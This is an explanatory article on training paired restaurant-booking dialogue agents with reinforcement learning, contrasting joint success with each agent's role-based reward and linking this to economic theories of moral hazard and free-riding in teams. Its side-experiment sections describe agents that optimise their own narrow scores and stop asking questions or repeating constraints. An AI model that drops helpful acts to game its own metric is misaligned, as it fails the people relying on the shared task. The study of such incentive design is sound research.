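# Training each dialogue agent on its own measure of success, and why the agents may stop helping each other

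## What counts as success in a cooperative dialogue?

A cooperative dialogue is a conversation between two parties who need each other to finish a task. Usually one knows what the task is and the other has the information needed to complete it, as when a customer books a train by phone. Computer programs called dialogue agents have provided the information in such conversations for decades. Researchers sometimes build a second agent to act as the customer, so that the two can practise on each other thousands of times without a person taking part. Both agents then need a score to learn from. That score can measure whether the conversation worked or whether each agent did its own job, and the two measures can give different results.

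### The restaurant task

A 
common example is finding a restaurant. The seeker is the agent with a goal that requires information, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant in the north of the city and getting its phone number. The provider is the agent with access to that information, through a database listing each restaurant's food, price range, area, address and phone number. Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a pair of agents for this kind of task in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, using restaurants in Cambridge.

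"Cheap", "Italian" and "north" are constraints that the offer must meet. The phone number is not a constraint, because the seeker has no preference about it and only needs to learn it. The agents converse through dialogue acts, which represent utterances without their exact wording. An inform act states a piece of information, as when the seeker says "Something cheap, please", and a request act asks for one, as when the provider says "What part of town?" Later the roles swap, when the seeker requests the phone number and the provider informs the seeker of it.

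In a short, successful conversation, the seeker might open with "cheap". The provider asks for the area, and the seeker answers "north". The provider then asks for the type of food, and the seeker answers "Italian". The provider searches the database and offers a restaurant. The seeker requests the phone number, gets it and says goodbye. In Papangelis and colleagues' system, an agent can perform only one act per turn, with at most one piece of information attached, so conveying all three constraints takes several turns.

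Each agent sees only part of the situation. The seeker has its own goal and a record of what the provider has told it, but it cannot query the database. The provider cannot look up the seeker's goal. It has a record of the constraints and requests it has heard, the details of the restaurant under discussion, and some statistics about its current search results, such as how many restaurants match and how much they vary in area or price. Those statistics can help it choose what to ask next. For example, a question about the area narrows the search a great deal if forty cheap restaurants are scattered across the city, but not if all forty are in the centre. The records can also be wrong. Papangelis and colleagues print one exchange in which the provider gave a full phone number but the seeker's language software recorded only the dialling code.

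### Rewards, and a game with two of them

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next act from what it knows so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this policy by trying out acts, receiving a number called the reward, and adjusting the policy to earn more reward over the whole conversation. A typical reward for a dialogue agent appears in Li, Park and colleagues (2021), *A Data-driven Approach to Estimate User Satisfaction in Multi-turn Dialogues*. The agent receives a large bonus if the conversation ends in success, a penalty of the same size if it ends in failure, and a much smaller penalty for every turn before the last, to keep conversations short. With a bonus of 20 and a turn penalty of 1 (illustrative figures), an agent that succeeds on its fourth turn collects 20 − 3 = 17, and one that succeeds on its sixth collects 15.

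The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes one learner in a world whose rules stay fixed. That assumption fails when both sides of the conversation are learning, because each agent is part of the other's world and keeps changing. Papangelis and colleagues therefore treat the dialogue as a stochastic game, which extends the one-learner model to several agents. It consists of

(n, S, A₁…Aₙ, T, R₁…Rₙ)

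where n is the number of agents, two in this case, and S is the set of states the conversation can be in. Aᵢ is the set of acts open to agent i. T gives the probability of passing from one state to another, given what the agents do. Rᵢ is the reward function of agent i, and it takes as its input the state and the acts of all the agents together. So an agent's reward can depend on its partner's behaviour, even though the agent controls only its own.

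The subscript on R matters a good deal. Nothing in the definition makes R₁ equal to R₂. A designer can make them equal by computing one number from the joint outcome and giving it in full to both agents, which is a shared reward. A designer can also make them exact opposites, as in chess. Between these lies the role reward, computed from how one agent did its own part. Two agents can thus have a task in common and still have different rewards; the word "cooperative" describes the task and settles nothing about the Rs. (The fit between the formalism and the restaurant is also a little loose. S stands for the full situation, whereas each agent's policy has to work from its own partial and sometimes mistaken record.)

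### Joint success and subjective success

By the standard test, a dialogue in this task succeeds only if the provider offers a restaurant that fits all of the seeker's constraints and answers all of the seeker's requests. This is joint success, which the literature also calls objective success. It gives no partial credit, so if the seeker wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the north and asks for its phone number, a provider that offers the right restaurant but leaves out the number has failed.

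Papangelis and colleagues distinguish subjective success, which is success by the measure attached to one agent's role, whether or not the joint goal is met. They describe two cases in which the agents' measures disagree. If the seeker leaves out a constraint and the provider respects everything it did hear, the provider succeeds by its own measure and the seeker fails. If the seeker states all its constraints and requests, but the provider ignores one of them or declares that it cannot help, the seeker succeeds and the provider fails.

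In the second verdict, the seeker counts as successful even though it ends up with the wrong restaurant. This makes sense only if the measure concerns the seeker's conduct. The seeker's job was to say what it needed, and it did. The same offer can appear in both cases, as the second and third rows below show.

| What the seeker does | What the provider does | Seeker's measure | Provider's measure | Joint goal |
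|---|---|---|---|---|
| States all three constraints and asks for the number | Offers a cheap Italian restaurant in the north and gives its number | success | success | met |
| Leaves out "north", asks for the number | Offers a cheap Italian restaurant in the south and gives its number | failure | success | not met |
| States all three constraints and asks for the number | Offers a cheap Italian restaurant in the south and gives its number | success | failure | not met |
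| Leaves out "north", asks for the number | Offers a cheap Italian restaurant that happens to be in the north and gives its number | failure | success | met |

The last row is not one of the two published cases, but it follows from the definitions. If both agents succeed by their own measures, they also succeed jointly, at least when each hears the other correctly. The reverse doesn't hold, because a lucky guess can meet the joint goal even after the seeker has done its part badly. Taken literally, the provider's measure also counts a truthful report that it has no such restaurant as a failure, although no better answer existed.

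### Users' opinions, and the PARADISE formula

In dialogue research, "subjective" more often means something else. Li and colleagues use it for measures based on questionnaires that users fill in after the conversation, about how accurate, likeable or annoying the system seemed. Subjective success in the role sense involves no opinion. A program can compute it from the seeker's goal and the conversation log, even when both agents are software. The two usages are easy to confuse. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), for instance, describes PARADISE as modelling "subjective" performance from objective measures, using the word to refer to what users think.

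PARADISE is the classic link between those opinions and success at the task. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed it in 1997 as a general way to compare spoken dialogue systems. They assumed that a system should aim at satisfying its users, and that satisfaction depends on getting the task done and on what the conversation costs along the way:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

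Here κ (kappa) measures task success. The evaluators compute it by comparing the information conveyed in each conversation with an answer key and correcting for chance: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the observed rate of agreement with the key and P(E) is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or the number of utterances used to repair a misunderstanding. N puts κ and the costs on one scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that seconds and utterances can be added together. To set the weights α and wᵢ, the evaluators collect users' satisfaction ratings and use linear regression to find the weights that best predict them. They can then estimate satisfaction for new conversations without another questionnaire.

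Walker and colleagues give an example with invented data on two train-timetable systems. System A checks every item explicitly ("Do you want to leave from Trento?"), while System B includes its guess in the next question and relies on the user to object if it is wrong. A gets the right information across more often, with a κ of 0.777 against 0.555. But the regression on the invented user ratings gives κ a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78, and B scores higher overall, at 0.44 against −0.44. The difference falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the example shows how a system can do the task better and still satisfy its users less.

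The κ in this formula measures the joint success of the system and the user. Walker and colleagues label each item of information with the party that has to learn it, but do not use the label in the evaluation. A wrong departure city therefore lowers κ by the same amount whether the user forgot to mention it or the system misheard it. PARADISE relates this joint success to users' opinions and does not measure how well each agent performed its own role.

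The formula is still used to describe satisfaction. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, fitted it to programmers' ratings of a coding assistant. They warned against using the fitted formula as a reward, because training an agent to maximise it would make the agent's wrong answers more convincing but no less wrong.

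### Helping acts

Walker and colleagues concede that their success measure, κ, gives no credit for useful information that nobody asked for. Much of what people would call helpfulness is unrequested in this way, and its effects appear in what happens next, if at all.

Suppose the seeker wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the north but has so far said only "cheap" and "Italian". The provider can offer the first match on its list, or it can use a turn to ask "What part of town?" The question doesn't find a restaurant, but it lets the seeker give an answer that the provider can use to make a better offer. Or suppose the seeker did say "north", but the provider misheard and offered a restaurant in the south. The seeker can repeat the constraint, but that turn also achieves nothing until the provider searches again.

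A helping act places a burden on the agent that does it, and its benefit comes through what the partner can then do. If the reward penalizes both agents for every turn, the partner shares the burden, but the helper still bears its own part. Asking for the price range again after already hearing it clearly is not a helping act, because it uses a turn and gives the partner nothing new to work with. An act can count as helping whatever the agent's motive and whether or not the agent gets anything back.

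Theories of joint action gave such acts a central place long before 2019. In "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman held that people who genuinely act together respond to one another, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other's part in it. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, takes that support to include actions whose only purpose is to further what the partner intends. On Hoffman's account, Bratman ends up requiring only a commitment to help in some relevant circumstance, which is much weaker than a commitment to help whenever one can.

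Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, turned similar ideas into a specification for computer agents. Their model, SharedPlans, lists the beliefs and intentions that agents need to carry out a plan together. In their running example of a dinner, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Even if both intend that dinner get made, Kate might take the only lasagna pan for her appetizer, reasoning that Dan could cook spaghetti instead. Grosz and Kraus therefore also require each agent to intend that its partner be able to do the partner's part.

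Grosz and Kraus also set a condition for when help is worthwhile. An agent considers a helpful act if it believes the act will lower its own overall cost of the group's activity by enough to justify the effort. That is why Dan chops an extra onion for Kate's mushroom puffs when he is already chopping onions for his sauce. Grosz and Kraus note that a more charitable rule would also count the savings to others, but they chose the simpler one.

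Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argue in *Referring as a collaborative process* that the two parties to a conversation try to minimise the work they do between them, from the first attempt at a description until both accept that the listener has understood. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. Older theories treated the speaker as working alone to find the shortest phrase that would let a listener pick out the right object. The principle explains why a speaker in a hurry may offer a description that he or she knows to be inadequate and count on the listener to help fix it. It also explains why a puzzled listener tends to ask something like "Kind of standing up?" rather than just "What?" The more specific question takes the listener more thought but saves the pair a round of guessing. In the restaurant dialogue, the equivalent is a provider that asks "Did you say north?"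 instead of the easier "Sorry?"

A helping act that lowers the total effort may still raise the helper's own, so whether it seems worth doing depends on whose effort is counted. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how partners share the work in practice: the listener asks for repeats or repairs, and the speaker offers more information. The provider's question about the area and the seeker's repeated "north" are similar, and acts of this kind became scarce when Papangelis and colleagues trained each agent on its own measure of success.

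## What happened when two dialogue agents were each trained on their own measure of success?

The finding comes from a side experiment. Papangelis and colleagues at Uber AI mainly wanted to know whether two agents could learn to converse by practising on each other, with both learning at once and communicating only through text they generated. Developers often train a provider against a simulated user, a program that plays the customer, but a good simulated user can be as hard to build as the provider itself. Learning from real customers produces better policies but takes thousands of conversations, even for a small task. A seeker that learns alongside the provider avoids both problems, as long as the two learn to complete the task together.

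Each agent observed only its partner's sentences and its own reward. The researchers did not use a critic that observes both agents during training, as some multi-agent methods do.

### From a sentence to an act and back

In each agent, a language-understanding model converts the partner's sentence into dialogue acts. For example, "What part of town do you have in mind?" becomes request(area). The agent adds these acts to its record of the conversation. Its policy then chooses an act in reply, and a language-generation model turns that act into a sentence for the partner.

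The researchers trained the models for understanding and generating language beforehand on DSTC2, a set of dialogues from the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge in which people asked a machine for restaurant information. Only the policies learned through conversation. The understanding models did well on test sentences, with F1 scores of 0.927 for the provider and 0.983 for the seeker. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much a model finds with how much of it is right. The generation models were scored on a version of BLEU, which measures how closely a sentence overlaps with reference sentences. The provider scored 0.86 and the seeker 0.53, because the people in the data had expressed many more things in many more ways than the machine had.

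Small errors in these models can ruin a conversation. In one training exchange, the seeker asked for a phone number and the provider's policy correctly chose to give it, but the generation model wrote a postcode. In another, the provider asked for the area and the seeker, whose policy was still only partly trained, named a type of food. With this many errors, a wrong offer often isn't the result of a bad decision by either agent, and an agent can save a failing dialogue by repeating itself.

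A policy chooses from 23 acts, which cover every type of act in DSTC2 but not every argument in the data. An act includes an argument, such as the area or the phone number, if its type takes one.

### The WoLF-PHC learning rule

To choose among these acts, the agents learned with WoLF-PHC, short for "Win or Learn Fast Policy Hill-Climbing", a rule that Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso designed for settings with several learners. It starts from ordinary Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total reward it can expect after choosing act a in situation s, and corrects the estimate after every act. Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014), in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, write the correction as

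Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the acts a′ available there. The number α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

Plain Q-learning would simply pick the act with the highest Q. Policy hill-climbing keeps a probability π(s,a) for every act and shifts some probability towards the best one at each step:

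π(s,a) ← π(s,a) + δ, if a has the highest Q in situation s

π(s,a) ← π(s,a) − δ / (|Aᵢ| − 1), for every other act

Here |Aᵢ| is the number of acts, so with 23 of them the other 22 share the loss. Suppose the provider asks about the area with probability 0.30, that act has the highest Q, and δ is 0.2. The probability rises to 0.50 and each of the other acts loses about 0.009. (Georgila and colleagues' version of the rule also stops any probability from falling below zero.)

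The "win or learn fast" part sets the size of δ. The agent keeps a running average of its past policies, π̃, which it updates on each visit to a situation:

π̃(s,a) ← π̃(s,a) + [π(s,a) − π̃(s,a)] / C(s)

C(s) counts the visits to state s so far. The agent estimates the reward it would get from its current policy and from its average policy. If Σ π(s,a)Q(s,a) is greater than Σ π̃(s,a)Q(s,a), it is "winning" and takes a small step. Otherwise it takes a larger one. Georgila and colleagues set the two steps at 0.05 and 0.2. The variable step is meant to make an agent with a good policy change slowly, so that its partner has time to adapt, and an agent with a bad policy change fast. In their experiments, the results with the variable step did not differ significantly from those with a fixed one, but both did better than plain Q-learning once the task grew beyond a very small size.

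An agent "wins" when it does better than its own past average, whether or not it beats its partner. The rule doesn't use the partner's reward, so an act that benefits only the partner becomes more likely only if the designer's reward function returns some of that benefit to the agent that performed it.

### A main reward that was already a mixture

Papangelis and colleagues describe their main reward in words and give no amounts. In shorthand, it comes to

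R(seeker) = G − c · T − u · M

R(provider) = G − c · T − v · N

G is positive if the dialogue achieves joint success and negative if it doesn't. T is the number of turns, and c is a small penalty per turn. M is the number of requests in the seeker's goal that the seeker never made, and u is the penalty for each. N is the number of requests the provider left unanswered, and v is the penalty for each. Both agents were therefore scored on the dialogue's outcome and length, and each was also penalized for its own omissions.

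The best system in the paper learned from a mixture of shared reward and role reward, so the agents' rewards were not fully separate. A reader could miss this, since elsewhere in the paper the researchers say only that each agent has its own reward because the objectives differ.

The individual terms also cover only requests such as the one for the phone number. Neither term penalizes the seeker for omitting a constraint or failing to repeat one, or the provider for failing to ask for one. Under the main reward, the provider could gain from asking "What part of town?" only through G.

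However, when Papangelis and colleagues define joint success for the evaluation, they remark that none of their models optimises it directly, and that they adjusted a standard reward to fit each agent's "perception". This is hard to reconcile with rewarding the agents for joint success. They may only have meant that the reward also contains other terms, or they may have meant that the program judged success from each agent's own record. In the second case, the main system was closer to separate training than the fuller description suggests. The fuller description is the better guide because it says explicitly that the restaurant must match the seeker's goal, but the contrast with the side experiment is a little less clear than it first appears.

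### How well the main systems did

The researchers trained four pairs of agents. Two pairs learned by supervised learning, copying the acts recorded in DSTC2. In the other two, the agents learned together using WoLF-PHC. For each method, one pair trained on dialogue acts passed directly between the agents, and the other trained with the language models. The WoLF pairs trained for 20,000 dialogues, and the supervised pairs made 200 passes over the data. The researchers then tested every pair on 1,000 dialogues in full text, with goals drawn from the DSTC2 test set. The figures below are averages over three cycles of training and testing.

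| Pair | How it learned | Joint success | Average reward | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperDAct | Copying, from dialogue acts | 44.23% | 4.42 | 10.89 |
| Supervised | Copying, from text | 46.30% | 6.68 | 8.65 |
| WoLF-DAct | Practice together, in dialogue acts | 52.56% | 7.84 | 9.81 |
| WoLF-PHC | Practice together, in text | 66.30% | 10.93 | 9.57 |

The pair that practised together in text beat its supervised counterpart by 20 percentage points. Both WoLF pairs differed significantly from their matching supervised pairs (p < 0.02). The text-trained pair also did about as well as a similar pair that Bing Liu and Ian Lane reported in 2017, which reached 64.7% in an easier setup without a learned generation model.

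Papangelis and colleagues think the WoLF agents did better most likely because their learning rule treats the conversation as a game between two learners. That may be part of the reason, since agents trained with policy-gradient methods, which assume a fixed environment, did worse than the WoLF-PHC and supervised pairs, though the researchers give no figures for them. But the supervised agents also had far less to learn from. They copied a limited set of recorded dialogues, while the WoLF agents had 20,000 attempts of their own and a reward that depended on what the test measured.

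Even the best pair failed on about a third of its goals. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the language and from having a learned partner. When the researchers removed the language models and used a rule-based simulated seeker, WoLF-DAct succeeded 95% of the time and SuperDAct 81%.

The supervised pairs, which were trained without any reward, also communicated poorly. Their dialogues failed most often because the seeker had not properly learned to make requests and the provider had not properly learned to answer them. Papangelis and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the machine tends to answer a request for a phone number by offering the restaurant again and then giving the number. That answer takes two acts, but these agents could perform only one per turn. The researchers also tried letting a supervised policy perform several acts per turn, but it did badly.

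They also suggest that the WoLF agents succeeded more often because they kept going for more turns before giving up. This fits the text pairs, where the WoLF agents took 9.57 turns and the others took 8.65. It doesn't fit the other two pairs, because WoLF-DAct succeeded more often than SuperDAct in fewer turns.

Two sample dialogues show how the best pair cooperated. In the first, the seeker wants a cheap Italian restaurant in any area. It asks for somewhere cheap, the provider asks which part of town, and the seeker replies "italian food". The provider then offers a restaurant in the centre and, when asked, gives its phone number and address. The seeker did not answer the provider's question, but the question gave it a turn to state its other constraint. In the second dialogue, the provider makes a suitable offer, the seeker replies that it does not care, and the provider says it is confused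 and asks the seeker to repeat its request. The seeker eventually gets the address it needs. The dialogues are clumsy, but the provider asks questions and tries to repair the conversation.

### The side experiment

Papangelis and colleagues pointed out that each agent's own measure of success can disagree with the joint one, then tried training the policies directly on these subjective measures to see whether the policies would improve. Overall performance was worse. They report that the agents ended up not helping each other reach the joint goal. For example, the provider did not make many requests, and the seeker did not repeat its informs after a wrong offer.

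The researchers describe this experiment in two sentences at the end of the evaluation, without a success rate or a formula for the new rewards. They also don't report how often the provider asked or the seeker repeated itself, and they include no sample dialogue to compare with the two from the main system. Their statement that performance was "not as good" could describe a fall from 66% to 60%, which would matter little, or a fall to 20%, which would be a serious warning.

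The missing formula may matter more than the missing rate. Papangelis and colleagues call the runs "similar" to the main ones, which leaves open whether each agent still received a small penalty for every turn. If it did, asking a question lowered the provider's score and gained it nothing under its own measure, which would explain why it rarely asked. If it didn't, there must be another explanation, perhaps that the provider had not learned to ask. It is also unclear whether the researchers retrained the pair that used text, the pair that used dialogue acts, or both. Wrong offers should be more common in text, so the seeker's failure to repeat itself would do more harm there.

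The researchers say that performance fell because the agents stopped helping each other. They could read the dialogues, and their two examples are specific enough to suggest that they did. Both examples are also acts that the subjective measures, as defined, do not reward. But the researchers describe no test that would separate this cause from others, such as restoring the provider's questions by hand and checking whether success recovered. The side experiment is good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but weak evidence of how often it occurred or how much it lowered performance.

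### The released code

Rerunning the experiment could supply the missing numbers, and the researchers made that easier by releasing their software. *Plato Dialogue System* (Papangelis, Namazifar and colleagues, 2020) describes the platform the agents ran on. The platform can train two agents at once or in alternation, and it logs each agent's situations, acts and rewards. The paper lists negotiation among the platform's uses, as a case where the agents' objectives are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed. It doesn't give a reward function, so readers can't tell from it what the agents in the side experiment were rewarded for.

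According to the project's instructions, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Plato Research Dialogue System*, a catalogue entry for the software, two agents can have different objectives and reward signals, and cooperating agents can share some of these, such as what counts as a successful dialogue. This matches the mixed reward of the main experiment, but it describes what the platform allows, not what any particular run used.

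The instructions include a command for training two restaurant agents with WoLF, and they invite users to write their own reward functions. They also encourage researchers to train a second agent in place of a simulated user whenever possible, so the side experiment is relevant to a practice they recommend. The catalogue lists the code as archived and last changed in September 2020.

### Two earlier pairs of learning agents

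Other researchers had trained both sides of a conversation before 2019, and their results help in judging how much weight the side experiment can bear. The first were English and Heeman (2005), in *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants*. Their two agents had to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room. Each piece was worth some points, and each agent had private preferences, such as wanting a lamp if the room had a red couch. At the end of every dialogue the program computed one score and used it to update both agents:

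score = w₁ · S − w₂ · L

S is the solution's quality, measured as the points for the five pieces minus a penalty for each violated preference of either agent. L is the length of the dialogue, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Both agents received the same number, so this is a shared reward.

Agents in this task could use a turn to tell the partner that a proposal violated one of their preferences, so that the partner could take it into account. English and Heeman compared the learned agents with a hand-written pair that never did this, in which one agent proposed and the other accepted everything. That pair finished in 11 interactions with an average quality of 33.62. The learned pairs, each the best of a batch of ten, took about 18 interactions and averaged 46.71, almost as good as the best hand-written pair. Under a shared reward, the agents learned to take extra turns when doing so improved the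 result.

English and Heeman's agents didn't reliably learn the best policies. With w₂ set to a tenth of w₁, 63% of the learned pairs reached the top score of about 44.8, and the others fell short by up to about a point, mainly because of differences in dialogue length. When English and Heeman gave length more weight, fewer runs found a good policy. They suspected that training both agents at once caused the problem, and their learning method was designed for a single learner. WoLF-PHC should work better when both agents are learning, but these results show that two runs with the same reward can end differently by chance. Papangelis and colleagues averaged results over three cycles for each of their main systems. If they did the same in the side experiment, chance could explain a small drop in performance, but probably not a large one.

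Georgila and colleagues gave separate rewards to two agents that negotiated over apples and oranges without knowing each other's preferences. One agent earned 300 points for each apple and 200 for each orange it ended up with, and the other earned 200 and 300. Each agent lost 10 points for every act it made. Neither received a bonus for a good joint result, so their rewards had less in common than those in the main restaurant system.

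Even so, the agents learned to cooperate. With four apples and four oranges to divide, their combined score is highest when one agent gets all the apples and the other gets all the oranges, which earns each 1,200 points before the penalty for acting. Splitting both fruits evenly would earn each only 1,000. After enough training, the WoLF agents settled on the better division, typically with one offer and one acceptance.

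With five of each fruit, the agents needed about 225,000 dialogues in each of five training rounds, or more than a million in all. The restaurant agents had 20,000. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the agents in the side experiment may not have finished learning. Papangelis and colleagues plot learning curves for their four main systems but not for the agents trained on subjective success.

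Neither of the earlier studies compared a shared reward with separate ones in the same task, so the side experiment is interesting even though it is brief. But the fruit negotiation shows that agents with separate rewards can still cooperate. A negotiator gets its fruit only through a deal that its partner accepts, so it has to offer something the partner wants. By contrast, a restaurant provider judged on the constraints it happened to hear can score well even if the seeker doesn't get the restaurant it wanted.

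## Why can an agent's own measure of success make helping unprofitable?

A provider that can score well without knowing everything the seeker wants has little reason to use a turn finding out. The following example shows how many points the pair can lose as a result. Its numbers are illustrative because Papangelis and colleagues gave no amounts for their rewards. Success earns 20 points, failure earns 0, and each extra turn subtracts 1. A turn is a full exchange, such as a question and its answer, or a repeated constraint and the new offer that follows it.

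### The price of a question and of a repeat

Suppose the seeker wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the north but has mentioned only "cheap" and "Italian". The database holds equal numbers of cheap Italian restaurants in three areas, and the conversation ends with the provider's offer. If the provider offers one at once, it meets the joint goal one time in three. If it first asks for the area, it succeeds nine times in ten, because it occasionally mishears the answer. The joint scores are

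offer at once: 1/3 × 20 = 6.7

ask first: 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17

By the provider's own measure, the offer only has to meet the constraints the seeker mentioned. Any cheap Italian restaurant does that, so an immediate offer earns the full 20. If the provider asks and the seeker answers "north", the offer has to meet that constraint too. The provider gets it right nine times in ten and loses 1 point for the extra turn, so asking earns 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 on average.

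Of the three points the provider loses by asking, one comes from the extra turn and two come from the answer, which gives the provider one more way to fail. Even without a penalty for turns, asking would earn 18 points and an immediate offer 20. It is unclear whether the agents in the 2019 side experiment were still penalized for each turn, but either way, a provider scored only on what the seeker had mentioned would have had a reason to ask for little information.

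Suppose the seeker has stated all its constraints once, but the provider mishears and offers a restaurant in the south. If the seeker gives up, the joint score is 0. If it repeats "north", the provider finds the right restaurant 80% of the time, and the joint score averages 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15. But the seeker's own measure is whether it said what it needed, which it has already done, so it scores 20 if it gives up and 19 if it repeats itself.

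| Act | Joint score | Score by the agent's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Provider offers at once | 6.7 | 20 |
| Provider asks for the area first | 17 | 17 |
| Seeker gives up after the wrong offer | 0 | 20 |
| Seeker repeats "north" | 15 | 19 |

In both situations, the act that is better for the pair is worse for the agent that performs it. This result doesn't depend on failure being worth exactly 0. If failure scored −20, the provider's question would raise the joint score from −6.7 to 15 but lower the provider's own score from 20 to 15.

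### The general rule

Let V be the value of success and c the cost of a helping act to the agent that performs it. Let Δp be the amount by which the act raises the chance of joint success, and Δq the amount by which it raises the chance of success by the agent's own measure. Then

helping is worth it jointly if Δp · V > c

helping is worth it privately if Δq · V > c

For the provider's question, Δp is about 0.57, so the joint gain is 11.3 points, well above the turn penalty of 1. But Δq is −0.1, so the provider's own score falls by 2 points even before the penalty. For the seeker's repeat, Δp is 0.8 and the joint gain is 16 points, but Δq is zero, so the penalty lowers the seeker's own score. An agent that learns to maximise its own score will drop any act that lowers it, however large the joint gain.

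The mismatch can also produce useless acts. If every cheap Italian restaurant in the database is in the north, the seeker adds nothing by saying "north". But a seeker scored on stating all its constraints would still use a turn to say it, because it would lose 20 points for leaving it out.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives a version of the rule in which each agent receives a share α of the team's gain. An act that raises the team's output by ΔY and requires the agent to give up κ is worthwhile for the team if ΔY > κ, but worthwhile for the agent only if α · ΔY > κ. In the game that Malenfant built to test language models against this rule, κ includes both a fee and the chance to earn a reward on the agent's own case, which it gives up when it looks up a danger for its partner. A provider would face a similar loss if, for example, it earned points for the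 number of customers it served in an hour.

### Free-riding in teams

Malenfant took the rule from the economics of teams, where the central result is Bengt Holmström's. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1981) studied people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each of them works, a situation economists call moral hazard. Each member puts in all of their own effort but receives only part of what it produces, so each is tempted to free-ride on the others.

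*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, works through the model. Each agent i chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that agent vᵢ(aᵢ). The efforts together produce an output x, and a sharing rule pays each agent an amount sᵢ(x) that depends only on x. The payments must add up to x. Under mild assumptions about the costs and the output, no such rule gives every agent an incentive to put in the efficient amount of effort, meaning the amount that maximises output minus the total cost of effort.

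The proof rests on the fact that the pay cuts needed to deter slacking add up to more than the team loses from it. Suppose one of two members slacks a little and output falls by one unit. At the efficient level of effort, the last unit of output takes about one unit of effort to produce, so slacking saves that member about one unit. To deter it, the rule has to cut the slacker's pay by at least as much. But nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut both members' pay by one unit, or two units in all. The team has lost only one unit, so a rule that always pays out exactly what the team earns can't cut total pay by two.

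For example, let two members' efforts, a₁ and a₂, produce an output of a₁ + a₂, and let an effort of a cost a member a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1 and leaves a surplus of 1. If the members split the output equally, each gains only half a unit from each unit of effort, so each chooses an effort of ½. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.75.

The solution is to stop paying the members everything the team produces. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. In the example, the bonus could be 0.8 each for an output of 2. A member who puts in full effort then earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and one who slacks while the other works earns nothing. An outsider keeps the remaining 0.4, or everything the team produces if it misses the target. Holmström saw this as a role for an owner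 who does not do the work, and thought it gave firms with such owners an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that the solution does not generally hold for people who dislike risk. This matters less for a learning agent, which usually maximises its average reward.

The restaurant agents differ from Holmström's team in two ways. First, their reward is a number, not money, so a designer can give both agents the full 20 points without taking them from anywhere. Second, every member of Holmström's team receives a share of the output. If the provider received half of the 11.3 points that its question adds to the joint score, it would gain 5.7 points and lose 1, so it would ask. Ordinary free-riding would therefore not have stopped it from asking in this example. Under its own measure, however, the provider receives no share of what the seeker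 gains, and the seeker's answer can lower the provider's score.

### Paying an agent to help

In Holmström's model, members choose only how hard to work. Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, let each agent choose both how much effort to put into its own task and how much to help with another agent's, which improves that agent's results. The employer uses the pay scheme to decide whether the agents specialise or help each other.

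Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, explains the idea with a simpler model, in which worker A's pay is

w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₀

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of two tasks, α₁ and α₂ set how much A's pay depends on each, and α₀ is a fixed salary. Suppose x₁ measures A's own task and x₂ measures a colleague's. If α₂ is zero, A gains nothing by helping with the colleague's task. If α₂ is positive, A is jointly responsible for that task and may have a reason to help. If α₂ is negative, as when an employer bases pay on how workers compare with each other, A gains when the colleague does badly. Itoh cites the economist Edward Lazear's work on the sabotage such comparisons can encourage.

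A dialogue agent trained only on its own measure has an α₂ of zero. In the worked example, a seeker that has left out "north" fails by its own measure and scores 0. If the provider asks a question, the seeker can complete its part with one extra turn and score 19. The provider loses 3 points by asking, so its α₂ would have to be 3/19, or about 0.16, for it to break even. In the other situation, the seeker loses 1 point by repeating itself and raises the provider's own score from 0 to 15, so an α₂ of 1/15 would be enough for the seeker to break even.

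These shares are small, but a smaller share would have no effect, because an agent either asks the question or doesn't. Itoh found something similar for a different reason. In the journal paper, the employer wants either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork, never just a little help.

Itoh finds that employers should pay for help only in some cases. Joint responsibility makes each worker's pay depend partly on someone else's luck and effort, which weakens the link between the worker's own effort and pay. If two salespeople share a territory, for instance, helping each other may raise sales, but it also makes each one's sales figures a poorer measure of how hard that person worked. Itoh shows that help can still be worth paying for. A worker who receives help puts less effort into the task, and if each extra hour is more tiring than the last, the employer can motivate that smaller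 effort for less money. When the same outside events affect both workers' results, however, basing pay on a comparison of the two may be better, since it separates effort from luck.

Much of this trade-off comes from the workers' dislike of risk, so it applies only loosely to software. A more direct reason to encourage help in the restaurant task is that the provider can't look up the seeker's goal.

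### Scoring the part or the outcome

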